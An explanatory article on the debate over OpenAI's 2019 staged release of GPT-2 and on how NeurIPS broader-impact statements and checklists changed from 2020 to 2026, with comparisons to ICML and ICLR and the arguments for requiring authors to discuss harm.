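# NeurIPS broader-impact statements and responsible-publication guidance after GPT-2

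## From GPT-2's staged release to a conference rule

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest meetings in machine learning, began in 2020 to require a broader-impact statement in every paper. This section described the good and bad consequences the work might have for society. A year later, NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist. Over the same period, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition founded by several large technology companies, drew up recommendations for researchers whose work other people might misuse. Both efforts were part of a wider debate about publication norms, the shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, in what detail and with what precautions.

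That argument became prominent in February 2019, when the research laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. The conference rule came a year later, but the evidence that GPT-2 led to it is weaker than the timing suggests.

### How machine-learning researchers publish

In most sciences, a paper counts once a journal accepts it, but machine-learning researchers rely mainly on conferences. Authors submit papers by a fixed deadline, other researchers review them, and authors present the accepted ones as talks or posters. NeurIPS accepted a little over 1,400 papers in 2019. A few program chairs run the selection each year and set the submission rules, so they can change what thousands of authors have to write.

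The chairs have much less control over what becomes public. Researchers commonly post preprints, versions of papers released before or without peer review, on the open archive arXiv. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) allowed this even for papers under review and asked only that reviewers not search for the preprints. A paper that the conference rejects can stay on arXiv.

Many researchers release their code along with the paper, and some also release a trained model's weights, the numerical values (or parameters) it acquires in training. Others can then use the weights to run or adapt the model at a small fraction of the original cost. With only the paper, they would have to collect the data, write the training code and pay for the computing again.

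Before GPT-2, AI researchers shared as much of their work as possible by default. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces this norm to early leaders of the field, who deliberately created it so that others could check each advance and build on it. Google had released its language model BERT in full less than six months before GPT-2 appeared, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed to the wave of research that followed BERT's release. EFF also noted that much of the leading work comes from companies with commercial reasons to keep code and data to themselves, and that an open culture gives them a social reason to publish anyway. On that view, a single prominent refusal to publish could do damage well beyond the one model.

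### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening a user typed, and it produced a nine-paragraph news story from two sentences about unicorns in the Andes. But OpenAI reported that only about half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects, that it could do badly on technical ones, and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

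OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses the lab feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social-media posts and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It expected withholding to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

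In May OpenAI moved from withholding the larger versions to what it called staged release, in which it published successively larger versions over time so that people could study misuse before the largest became public. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with outside partners. Its reasons for releasing the second size mostly concerned other people. OpenAI judged that many groups could already train something similar, and it weighed how soon they were likely to do so, the demand for beneficial uses, and any signs of abuse. The literature gives two sets of figures for the model sizes because OpenAI's later posts count the parameters differently.

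| Release in 2019 | Parameters, OpenAI's early count | Parameters, OpenAI's later count |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million |
| May | 345 million | 355 million |
| August | 762 million | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million |

OpenAI published a technical report and a first set of lessons with the August version. It wrote that coordination among laboratories was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had told it that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had released a full-size model. The developers of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, had also adopted a staged release. Partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first picked out some of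 GPT-2's better articles. Automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9%. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the report had found no attempts at malicious use and several useful applications, such as code completion, and it recommended both staged release and research partnerships for future models.

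By the end of that month, two recent master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had put a full-sized replica of GPT-2 online. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they built it. They modified Grover's public code, rebuilt the missing dataset by following links that Reddit users had upvoted, and trained the model with about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google supplied. Neither student had worked on language modelling before. On most standard datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as the original. The students argued that delaying release protects nobody if so many people can replicate the model, and that defenders need large models to recognise text generated by large models.

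Another would-be replicator, the independent researcher Conor Leahy, had announced on Twitter a plan to release a copy of GPT-2 in open defiance of OpenAI. But Leahy dropped the plan after talking with OpenAI and other researchers, according to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Addendum*, a technical note on the copy, Leahy conceded that it was probably weaker than the original but thought that someone could still use it as a shortcut to a better one. The two cases show that the restraint depended on persuasion and lasted until one capable group was not persuaded.

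OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Larger language models had come out since August, but OpenAI said it wanted to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Readers in the Cornell survey had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could tune GPT-2 to write their propaganda. OpenAI still had no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

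The lack of observed misuse is evidence against the worst fears of February 2019, since a model nearly as convincing as the largest GPT-2 had been free to download for over two months. It can't show that the delay prevented any harm, because the record would look much the same whether the model was harmless or was dangerous but released carefully.

### The quarrel over withholding

Academics who worked on language processing reacted badly to the announcement. Howard (2019) summed up their reaction a day later in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, writing that they saw the model as nothing special and thought OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate hype. CSET reports that people in AI policy were largely pleased, even those who doubted that this particular model was very risky.

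Part of the academics' complaint was about ordinary scientific checking. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, granted that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, but thought that a field full of broken promises could not rely on reputation. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, was less troubled. He pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that the laboratory had published hundreds of raw samples and stated how many tries each showpiece had taken, which was more than many papers offered. This is a fair answer about the quality of the text, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to probe the full model for bias or build a detector for it. For that reason, EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access. The later partnerships partly met this request, for four chosen institutions.

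Zhang also disputed how dangerous GPT-2 was, dividing risky technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about them protects nobody, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everyone knows it exists. Stalin could erase rivals from photographs because few people suspected that photographs could be altered, whereas society had come through thirty years of Photoshop more or less intact. Zhang put GPT-2 in the same category as Photoshop and thought its writing wasn't even good, since it gave unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

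In a reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Eric Zelikman (2019) worried mainly about astroturfing, the manufacture of fake grassroots support. Somebody had flooded the US telecommunications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were detected because they followed almost the same template. A model that writes endless short, varied comments would remove that clue, and it would hardly need to stay coherent over a whole page. Public awareness would not help much either, because readers who know that some commenters are machines still cannot tell which ones. Zelikman makes the stronger argument in this exchange about text generators in general, but what OpenAI had observed by November did not support it as a forecast about GPT-2.

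No one could prove much about OpenAI's motives. Before the announcement, it had let a few journalists use the full model but given academics no access, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. EFF complained that the headlines were based on a bullet-point list of risks rather than anything like a rigorous assessment. Lowe agreed that OpenAI gained from the attention and that outsiders could not rule out publicity as its main aim, but found the stated concern believable coming from people Lowe knew personally. Lowe argued that the problem was real even if the motive was bad, and that famous researchers were teaching students to ignore it through their sarcasm.

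Howard estimated in February that training a copy would take roughly $50,000 to $100,000 and at least a couple of months, and the Brown replication later confirmed the cost. A government trying to sway an election could easily find that money, but a small company or volunteer group trying to detect the propaganda could not, so withholding the model most hindered the people least likely to do harm. Howard still saw value in a warning period, like the one in computer security when a researcher who finds a flaw lets others prepare before publishing the details, but he ended up undecided. EFF rejected the analogy because security researchers wait for a vendor to fix the flaw and then disclose it, whereas GPT-2 had no vendor, fix or disclosure date. The staged release that OpenAI adopted in May partly met this objection, since it at least committed the laboratory to moving toward release. Zhang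 had been willing to accept a short delay with a fixed end.

The defence of the staged release that held up best did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Zelikman called the model a toy example, useful because the field should build its habits on low-stakes cases before the hard ones arrive. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that a field without historical examples has to generate its own. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was pointless for a model so easy to copy, but that it might be valuable as a precedent. It did become one, with mixed results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, records that Stability AI began a gradual release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) noted that anyone could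 by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. He also quoted a retrospective in which Clark compared the episode to a problem traders face, that they can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

### Did the quarrel produce the NeurIPS rule?

Lowe had proposed that machine-learning researchers find somewhere better than Twitter to settle their standards, perhaps a workshop at a conference such as NeurIPS, and perhaps go through a "safety checklist" before releasing work. A year later NeurIPS required impact statements, and a year after that it had a checklist. It is easy to infer a connection from this sequence.

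The idea behind the rule is older than GPT-2. In 2018 Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and several colleagues proposed that peer reviewers should expect papers to discuss both their negative and positive effects. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on ethical, social and governance issues in AI that same year. When the 2020 requirement appeared, NeurIPS referred authors who wanted to know its motivation to the Hecht group's paper and blog post, and to a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford. Its answers for authors do not mention GPT-2 or OpenAI's release policy. The call for papers gave its own brief reason, asking for the statement "in order to provide a balanced perspective", as quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, a forum post from February 2020.

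The requirement also addressed a different problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-2's weights and code. NeurIPS asked authors to write about the broader impact of their work, but did not regulate what they released.

Other controversies were closer to the rule in both time and subject. In December 2019, two months before the call for papers, a NeurIPS poster presented software that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Google, attacked it as harmful to transgender people, and a long public argument followed about whether conferences should accept such research. Katherine Heller, one of the conference's diversity and inclusion chairs, could not recall comparable pushback on ethics at NeurIPS before. Weeks earlier, researchers had criticised a paper on predicting prison sentences at another large conference. These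 disputes concerned classification, bias and surveillance, so a ban on releasing large language models would not have affected the research in question.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), who studied the statements, also explain the requirement in broad terms, as a response to growing awareness of the negative consequences of algorithmic systems. A Nature news report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, placed the rule in the context of a year of scrutiny and controversy around AI. But the report dates from December 2020, and much of that year's controversy came after the February call. The dispute over PULSE, a program that turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man, began in June, so it cannot have prompted the rule.

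Direct testimony from the people who made the decision would be the best evidence, but there is little of it. The NeurIPS (2020) press release names Hugo Larochelle of Google Brain as general chair and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato of Facebook, Raia Hadsell of DeepMind, Maria Florina Balcan of Carnegie Mellon University and Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University as program chairs. None of the five came from OpenAI. In an opening statement to the press, Larochelle (2020) discussed tutorials, affinity groups and the software for virtual poster sessions, left the main programme to Ranzato, and mentioned neither the impact statements nor GPT-2. Iason Gabriel, the DeepMind philosopher who led the conference's new ethics review, came closest to giving an explanation. Gabriel said that no single paper had been decisive, and that without a process something troubling would probably have got through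 that year. But Gabriel was speaking of the review of flagged papers, not the statements that every author had to write.

The same small circle of people was thinking about both GPT-2's release and the NeurIPS rule. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, had commented on drafts of OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, and his centre later wrote the guide for NeurIPS authors. GPT-2 was also the loudest publication dispute of 2019, and it probably played some part in how the chairs' colleagues received the new rule in 2020. But NeurIPS would more likely than not have adopted something similar without GPT-2, because the Hecht proposal, the workshops and the anger over the face-generating software did not depend on it.

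GPT-2's documented influence was on a different institution, the Partnership on AI. According to OpenAI's timeline, the two organizations held a dinner on publication norms in the months after the announcement, and by the summer of 2019 they had begun a joint project on what scientists should ask themselves before publishing. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment and that debating it had exposed many subtle problems in deciding when and how to publish. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it would continue the work through the Partnership's project.

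## What NeurIPS has required since 2020

The program chairs left little record of why they adopted the broader-impact rule, but they set out its requirements for authors in several places. Their instructions were not always consistent, and neither were those of later chairs. In 2026, NeurIPS still had two official versions of the same checklist question online, and only one covered benefits as well as harms.

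### The 2020 statement

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) introduced the broader-impact requirement as one of eight changes that year. Authors had to state the wider effects their work might have, including its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and cover both good and bad outcomes. The call gave no further guidance on content.

NeurIPS (2020) gave more guidance in its formatting template, the file that authors write their papers in. It set aside an unnumbered section at the end of the paper and suggested discussing who might benefit from the research, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method made use of biases in the data. These prompts suit a finished system, such as a program that scores loan applications, much better than they suit a theorem.

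NeurIPS anticipated this difficulty and offered an exemption, but its template and FAQ worded it differently. Under the template, authors who believed that the section did not apply to them could say so. The FAQ limited the exemption to work that was very theoretical, or so general that nobody foresaw a particular application. A researcher with an applied paper who considered ethics someone else's responsibility could therefore claim the exemption under the template's wording but not under the FAQ's. Even exempt authors had to include the section in both the version that reviewers read and the final one.

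The FAQ also supplied wording to copy. Theorists could write that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Other researchers could fill in an outline that gave a positive impact, then a negative one, then a caution about what might happen if the system failed. NeurIPS also pointed authors to a published paper with a worked example. This guidance helped researchers who had never written such a statement, but it also let them comply without much thought.

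NeurIPS limited papers to eight pages of content but allowed additional pages for the impact statement and references. Shortening the statement therefore gave authors no extra room to describe their research.

NeurIPS was less clear about how ethics could affect a paper's acceptance. According to the call, it could reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of scientific quality, for instance if the methods, applications or data reinforced unfair bias, or if the work's main purpose was to cause harm. But according to the FAQ, it could not reject a submission solely because of its broader-impact section. Reviewers would only check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately.

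The two statements are consistent if the first is about the research and the second is about the write-up. NeurIPS could then reject a paper for what the work did, but not for describing the consequences badly. The chairs probably meant this. Authors still had some reason to be uneasy, because the impact section was the obvious place for a reviewer to look for ethical trouble, and a candid author might invite a complaint that a vaguer author would have avoided. Michael Littman, speaking for the organisers in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), said that a paper flagged for ethical concerns would go to a second set of reviewers and would need their approval to be accepted.

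Littman also said that norms for the statements were not yet well established and would probably develop over the next several conferences, and NeurIPS rewrote the rule at the next one.

### The 2021 checklist

In 2021 new program chairs replaced the mandatory section with a checklist for authors to complete. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they had considered authors' feedback from a survey of the 2020 conference, a workshop there on broader impacts, and the practices of other research communities. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs gave no survey figures, so it is hard to know whether the demand for flexibility came mostly from authors who had taken the statement seriously and found the format awkward, or from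 authors who would rather not have written one.

The chairs also wanted to bring the impact statement together with the reproducibility checklist, which NeurIPS had run separately since 2019, as parts of responsible research. They put the questions in the template so that authors would think about them early, while still writing. They borrowed some of the wording from the reproducibility checklist, drew on other conferences' ethics questions, and tested drafts on volunteers. They said they wanted to burden authors as little as possible.

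Only one of the 18 questions in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) covers the subject of the 2020 statement: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Most of the others cover matters such as limitations, proofs, error bars, computing resources, licences, and the pay of people hired to label data. The chairs did not explain why they no longer asked about positive impacts. They may have thought that researchers need little prompting to describe the benefits of their work, since the introduction to a paper usually does so already.

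Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and could add a short justification. Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that "yes" was generally better, but that "no" was fine in some cases and would not be a reason for rejection. The chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward rather than punish authors who were open about limitations and possible harms. This addressed the worry that candour might count against authors. But NeurIPS had received more than 9,400 full submissions the year before, so the chairs could hardly check that every reviewer complied.

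Because "no" was an acceptable answer on the checklist, a paper could now be accepted without discussing its consequences, as long as its authors disclosed the omission there. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), a study by a team that again included Hullman and Diakopoulos, describes the impact discussion under the new rules as encouraged but not required. NeurIPS itself was less consistent. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) state that submissions "are expected to include" a discussion of negative impacts and of how to reduce any risks the authors identify.

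Authors who wrote such a discussion could put it wherever it fitted best, but it now counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine, and on its style-files page NeurIPS (2021) allowed only the checklist and references to go beyond it. Most authors therefore had more room for their science. A group whose 2020 statement had taken up half a page could keep it in full and still gain half a page. But authors now had an incentive to cut their discussion of harm, because they could use the space for results. The chairs only encouraged them to give priority to societal impacts when using the extra page.

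The checklist was also less visible to readers than the statement had been. The 2020 statement was part of the published paper, whereas in 2021 the chairs only encouraged including the checklist as an appendix to accepted papers. In a later blog post, NeurIPS (2021) said the checklist had "consolidated the effort started in 2020". That is a fair description of the effort on responsible research in general, but too favorable a description of what happened to the impact statement.

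### The Code of Ethics and the 2026 checklist

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) described it in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* as the product of several years' work and a first version that would change with the field. The Code largely continued NeurIPS's earlier ethics work and involved some of the same people. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji thanked, among others, Ranzato, one of the program chairs who introduced the impact statement; Gabriel, who had led the first ethics review; and Beygelzimer, one of the chairs behind the checklist.

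The NeurIPS guidance first covers harm done during research, such as underpaying crowd workers or collecting people's data without consent. It then lists eight areas in which research might do harm once released: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. For most of these, researchers only have to consider or communicate the danger, but there are a few firm limits. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. The guidance also proposes ways to reduce harm, including safeguards for releasing risky models.

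The Code did not bring back the 2020 section. Authors should be open about known or anticipated consequences, but they can do this in the checklist or in a separate section. The Code did provide a fuller standard for judging papers. In 2021, authors confirmed that they had read and followed the ethics review guidelines. By 2026, they had to say whether their research conformed to the Code "in every respect" and explain any special circumstances if it did not.

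NeurIPS has also made the consequences of violating the Code heavier. On the Code's page, it reserves the right to refuse to present work that violates the rules. In its 2026 conference handbook, NeurIPS (2026) adds that it may investigate at any time, even after publication, and that penalties may include withdrawing a paper's published status and informing the offenders' institutions.

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2023) still required authors to complete the checklist, but on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews, so they did not need to include it in the final PDF of an accepted paper. The template for the 2026 conference puts the checklist back in the paper, with 16 questions (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must now include their answers in the final version, and NeurIPS publishes them with the paper.

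Question 10 of the 2026 template asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Through at least 2023, the question covered only negative impacts. The 2023 guidelines for NeurIPS reviewers mentioned only those and still used the question's 2021 number, 1c. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's main conferences, based its 2023 guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and also asked only about negative impacts (ICML, 2023). NeurIPS most likely changed the wording in 2024, when it moved the checklist from its website back into the template and renumbered the questions.

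NeurIPS did not make the change everywhere. In April 2026, its separate page of checklist guidelines still asked whether authors had discussed negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". The 2026 handbook also mentions only negative impacts. In the template itself, the advice under question 10 covers only harms and how to reduce them, not what would count as a benefit or how to support a claim of one. An author who discusses only harms has followed the handbook but, strictly speaking, should answer "no" in the template. The return of positive impacts therefore looks more like a drafting change than a considered change of policy.

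| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What authors complete | Separate section | 18-question checklist in the paper | Checklist on OpenReview | 16-question checklist in the paper |
| Impacts in the main question | Positive and negative | Negative | Negative | Positive and negative |
| Page limit at submission | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Impact discussion counts towards limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the main text |
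| Section or checklist in the published paper | Yes | Optional | No | Yes |

### One paper under three sets of rules

Suppose a research group has built a model that produces realistic photographs of faces from written descriptions. The group trained it on two million portraits copied from a photo-sharing site and plans to release the weights.

In 2020 the group would have had to write a section on the model's broader impact. Following the prompts, it might have said that film and game studios would benefit, that people could suffer if somebody used the model to impersonate them, that the model might fail more often on some kinds of faces, and that the portraits over-represented certain groups. The section could have been a paragraph or two pages long without taking space from the results. The stock statement that the work has no foreseeable consequences would have been plainly untrue of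 this model, but according to the FAQ it would not by itself have led to rejection.

A year later, the group would have had to answer question 1(c). Two sentences about fake profiles in the conclusion would have been enough for a "yes", with no need to mention the film studios. The group could also have answered "no" without giving a reason. But it would have faced direct questions about the portraits, including whether it had discussed how the people in them had consented and whether the data contained personally identifiable information. The 2020 prompts had mentioned data only in connection with bias. For this paper, the checklist would therefore have required less about the model's effects on society than the 2020 prompts did, and more about how the group had made it.

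The 2026 rules require the most of the group. It has to discuss both benefits and harms to answer "yes" to question 10, and add a sentence or two saying where in the paper the discussion is. It can hardly claim that the question doesn't apply, because the template's example is almost the same case: authors who improve the quality of generative models can reasonably point out that others could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. The group should consider harm when the model works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. For example, somebody could misuse the model to make a convincing fake profile, or the model could wrongly produce a caricature from a description of someone's ethnicity.

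The group then has to say what safeguards it has put in place for releasing the model, whether it respected the photo-sharing site's terms of service, and, if it also publishes the portraits, how it avoided releasing unsafe images. If it answers "no" to question 10, it should explain why the paper doesn't address societal impact. Readers of the published paper can see all these answers.

The same changes make very little difference for a more abstract paper. If the group had invented a general method for training neural networks slightly faster, it could have written one sentence in 2020, marked "n/a" in 2021, and marked "N/A" with a short explanation in 2026. The template says researchers need not point out that a generic training algorithm could help people build deepfake generators faster. So the rule changes have mattered mainly for applied papers and for papers on methods with an obvious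 use.

### How far the rules became softer

The 2021 change softened the duty to write about social consequences. Under the 2020 rules, the face-generation paper had to include a statement about them. Since 2021, authors have been able to answer "no" when asked whether their paper discusses them. Any discussion can now be in the introduction, the conclusion or an appendix, so readers no longer know where to look for it.

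The impact discussion competes with the science for a paper's nine pages, but authors can move it out of the main text. In 2026 appendices have no page limit, and NeurIPS lets authors put the evidence for their checklist answers there. The handbook also allows an impact discussion in the supplementary material, though it confusingly adds that the discussion may not exceed the page limit. Reviewers may never see a discussion that has been moved, because NeurIPS tells authors to think of the appendix as "optional reading" for reviewers.

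On enforcement, the rules have become stricter. In the 2020 call, NeurIPS warned that it might reject papers without review for breaking the style rules or the page limit, but it made no such threat about a missing impact section. In 2026 a paper without the checklist faces desk rejection, which means that the organisers turn it down before any reviewer assesses it. This applies to a paper of pure theory as much as to a face generator. The template also asks for a justification of every answer, even "N/A", where in 2020 authors could simply state that the section did not apply. (The separate guidelines page still calls justifications optional.)

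But desk rejection only ensures that papers include the checklist, not that anyone has thought about question 10, on broader impacts. NeurIPS treats some other questions as more important. In the template, it warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to the question about whether the abstract and introduction state the paper's claims accurately or, for papers with experiments, to the one about reproducibility. It gives no such warning for broader impacts. It is also unclear how much weight the answers carry. NeurIPS says in the template that it will ask reviewers to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in the handbook it only invites them to "feel free to use" it as a tool.

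NeurIPS weakened the requirement in 2021 and has since restored part of it. It again asks authors about benefits, they should give reasons for their answers, and the answers appear in the published paper. NeurIPS has not brought back the separate section or the extra space outside the page limit, the two features that made the 2020 rule a requirement to write something.

### ICML and ICLR

The other two leading general machine-learning conferences have made different choices. ICML at first followed NeurIPS. In its 2023 guidelines, ICML told authors to check their papers against questions adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, and asked reviewers to take the guidelines into account. But in 2024 it began to require an impact statement in a separate section at the end of every paper, outside the page limit, and it kept this rule in 2025. NeurIPS had asked for nearly the same thing in 2020, and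 ICML likewise supplied a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing in particular to highlight.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has asked for less writing than NeurIPS. Authors have to follow its code of ethics, but the ethics statement was optional in its 2025 instructions. The statement could be up to a page long and did not count towards the page limit.

Both conferences left authors free space for the subject, which NeurIPS has not done in the main text since 2020. ICML tried questions modelled on the NeurIPS list and then went back to a separate section, which suggests that the problems with the first NeurIPS statements did not make a checklist necessary. However, ICML also offered a stock sentence, so authors could still easily avoid discussing the subject.

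## The case for asking authors to write about harm

The stock sentences that NeurIPS and ICML supplied fell far short of what the idea's first advocates had wanted. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a March 2018 proposal that NeurIPS later recommended to its authors, called on peer reviewers throughout computing to insist on a rigorous discussion of good and bad effects, not just a mention. Papers and grant applications already described plenty of benefits, so in practice the change would make authors write about harm. Hecht and his colleagues belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a body of young researchers that he chaired. He warned in a Nature interview (Gibney, 2018, *The ethics of computer science*) that computer scientists would otherwise go on developing products blindly, and that their field might end up alongside the oil and tobacco industries.

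### Why a list of benefits is incomplete

Hecht and colleagues compared their field's papers to a medical literature that reported the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. An engineer who writes that a robot will cut the cost of caring for old people at home has made a claim about society, but has considered only the evidence of benefit. More than a million people in the United States worked in home health care, and under the proposal, reviewers would have rejected a grant application for such a robot if it ignored their jobs. This argument is about rigour as much as ethics, so even a reviewer who thinks conferences should not judge morality can accept it.

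The medical comparison is limited because a drug trial can measure cures and side effects in the same patients, while a robotics experiment doesn't measure unemployment. It is a good criticism of one-sided claims, but it doesn't tell authors how to find the harms, and it hardly applies to a mathematical paper with no claimed benefit to society.

Hecht and colleagues wanted authors to cite research or reputable journalism for each effect they claimed. They suggested that reviewers be lenient at first, perhaps requiring authors to discuss only harms that had already drawn significant media coverage. That test would be simple to apply, but it would miss new harms, which a paper's authors may be the first to notice.

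They wanted authors whose work seemed likely to do more harm than good to describe the laws, technologies or further research that could change the balance. They wanted conferences to publish the paper even if nothing would. The penalty would come later, when universities and other employers considered a researcher's record of choosing harmful projects in hiring and promotion, as they already did with plagiarism. NeurIPS adopted the discussion of both benefits and harms without this pressure from employers.

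In their proposal, Hecht and colleagues also anticipated the objection that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make predictions whenever they promise benefits. Some harms, such as driverless cars putting drivers out of work, had been obvious for years. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to write boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing. This second reply is less convincing, because readers may take a stock paragraph as a sign that somebody has checked for harms.

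### What ethics boards and grant rules had shown

Other fields had been asking researchers about the consequences of their work for decades. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2021) compared the NeurIPS rule with three older arrangements.

| Arrangement | Research covered | Effects considered | Good or bad | When |
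|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | Includes later uses | Both | After the research |
| Institutional review boards | Work on human subjects | From the research itself | Both | Before |
| Some other computing conferences | Varies | From the research itself | Both | After |
| Funding bodies | All | Includes later uses | Mainly good | Before |

Institutional review boards are committees that approve research on people before it starts. Surveys suggest that researchers generally consider them useful and necessary, despite complaints about bureaucracy. But boards vary widely in what they decide, even though they only have to consider the people taking part in a study. Conference reviewers who have to judge effects on society face a much vaguer task, and will probably disagree even more.

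In 2015, the computer-networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without telling them. After a long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues took this as evidence that ethical oversight by peers works less well when a research community has not yet agreed on its norms.

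Grant rules are closer in subject to the NeurIPS statement. The US National Science Foundation judges applications partly on their broader impacts, but it asks about benefits to society, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. A British funding council asked about harm directly in an experiment by Owen and Goldberg, which Prunkl and colleagues describe. Nanoscience applicants had to list any environmental, health, societal or other risks their work might create. Very few discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and told interviewers that they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who looked beyond such matters had involved specialists from other disciplines.

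This result is a bad sign for NeurIPS. The nanoscientists had funding at stake and could still change their plans, whereas NeurIPS authors had finished their research and were trying to meet a paper deadline.

### Four routes from a paragraph to less harm

Prunkl and colleagues hoped the rule would bring four benefits, which they called anticipation, action, reflection and awareness, and coordination, but they thought success was "by no means guaranteed". Each benefit depends on a series of steps that begins when an author writes a paragraph, and each series is likely to fail at a different point.

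Asking authors to write about harm could help others anticipate it, because authors know where their system fails and can often guess its uses before a regulator has heard of it. If they write this down and the right person reads it, a safeguard might be ready before the product is, instead of years afterwards. At least for effects on society, the weakest step is getting from technical knowledge to a prediction, since the nanoscientists knew their materials well and still listed no such effects. Authors are likely to do much better at predicting technical failures.

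The next step is for somebody to act on the warning. Other researchers could look for a fix, legislators could write a rule, or the public could pressure a company. The most likely failure here is that the warning never reaches a reader with the power to act. A legislator's adviser would have to find one useful paragraph among well over a thousand papers and then persuade other people to care about it. Other researchers are the most promising audience because they already read the papers and can publish fixes in their own.

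Requiring a statement about harm is most likely to work by making authors reflect, because that doesn't depend on anyone reading the statement. An author who has to fill in the section may consider for the first time who could suffer from the work, and may choose the next project differently. A mandatory rule also reaches people who would never have volunteered to think about this. But reflection may not change which projects researchers choose, because a doctoral student with qualms about face recognition still needs publications and a job. Acting on those qualms would be easier if hiring committees considered researchers' choice of projects, as Hecht and colleagues wanted.

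Coordination depends on somebody comparing many statements, finding out which risks researchers agree on and which they dispute, and taking the results to policymakers or experts in other fields. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on dialogue between disciplines in AI ethics, describes a related benefit, that statements can give lay readers a guide to new technology. Academics later studied the statements in bulk, so comparing them is feasible. The main weakness is that statements may not be candid. Researchers at companies have reasons to play down risks that might cost their employer money or lead to a lawsuit, and authors in a hurry copy stock wording. A hundred papers with the same sentence about bias could look like consensus even if few of their authors had thought about it.

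### How the rule could backfire

Prunkl and colleagues listed six risks. Statements might be uninformative or biased, and researchers might come to resent both the task and responsible research in general. The research community might also split along political or institutional lines.

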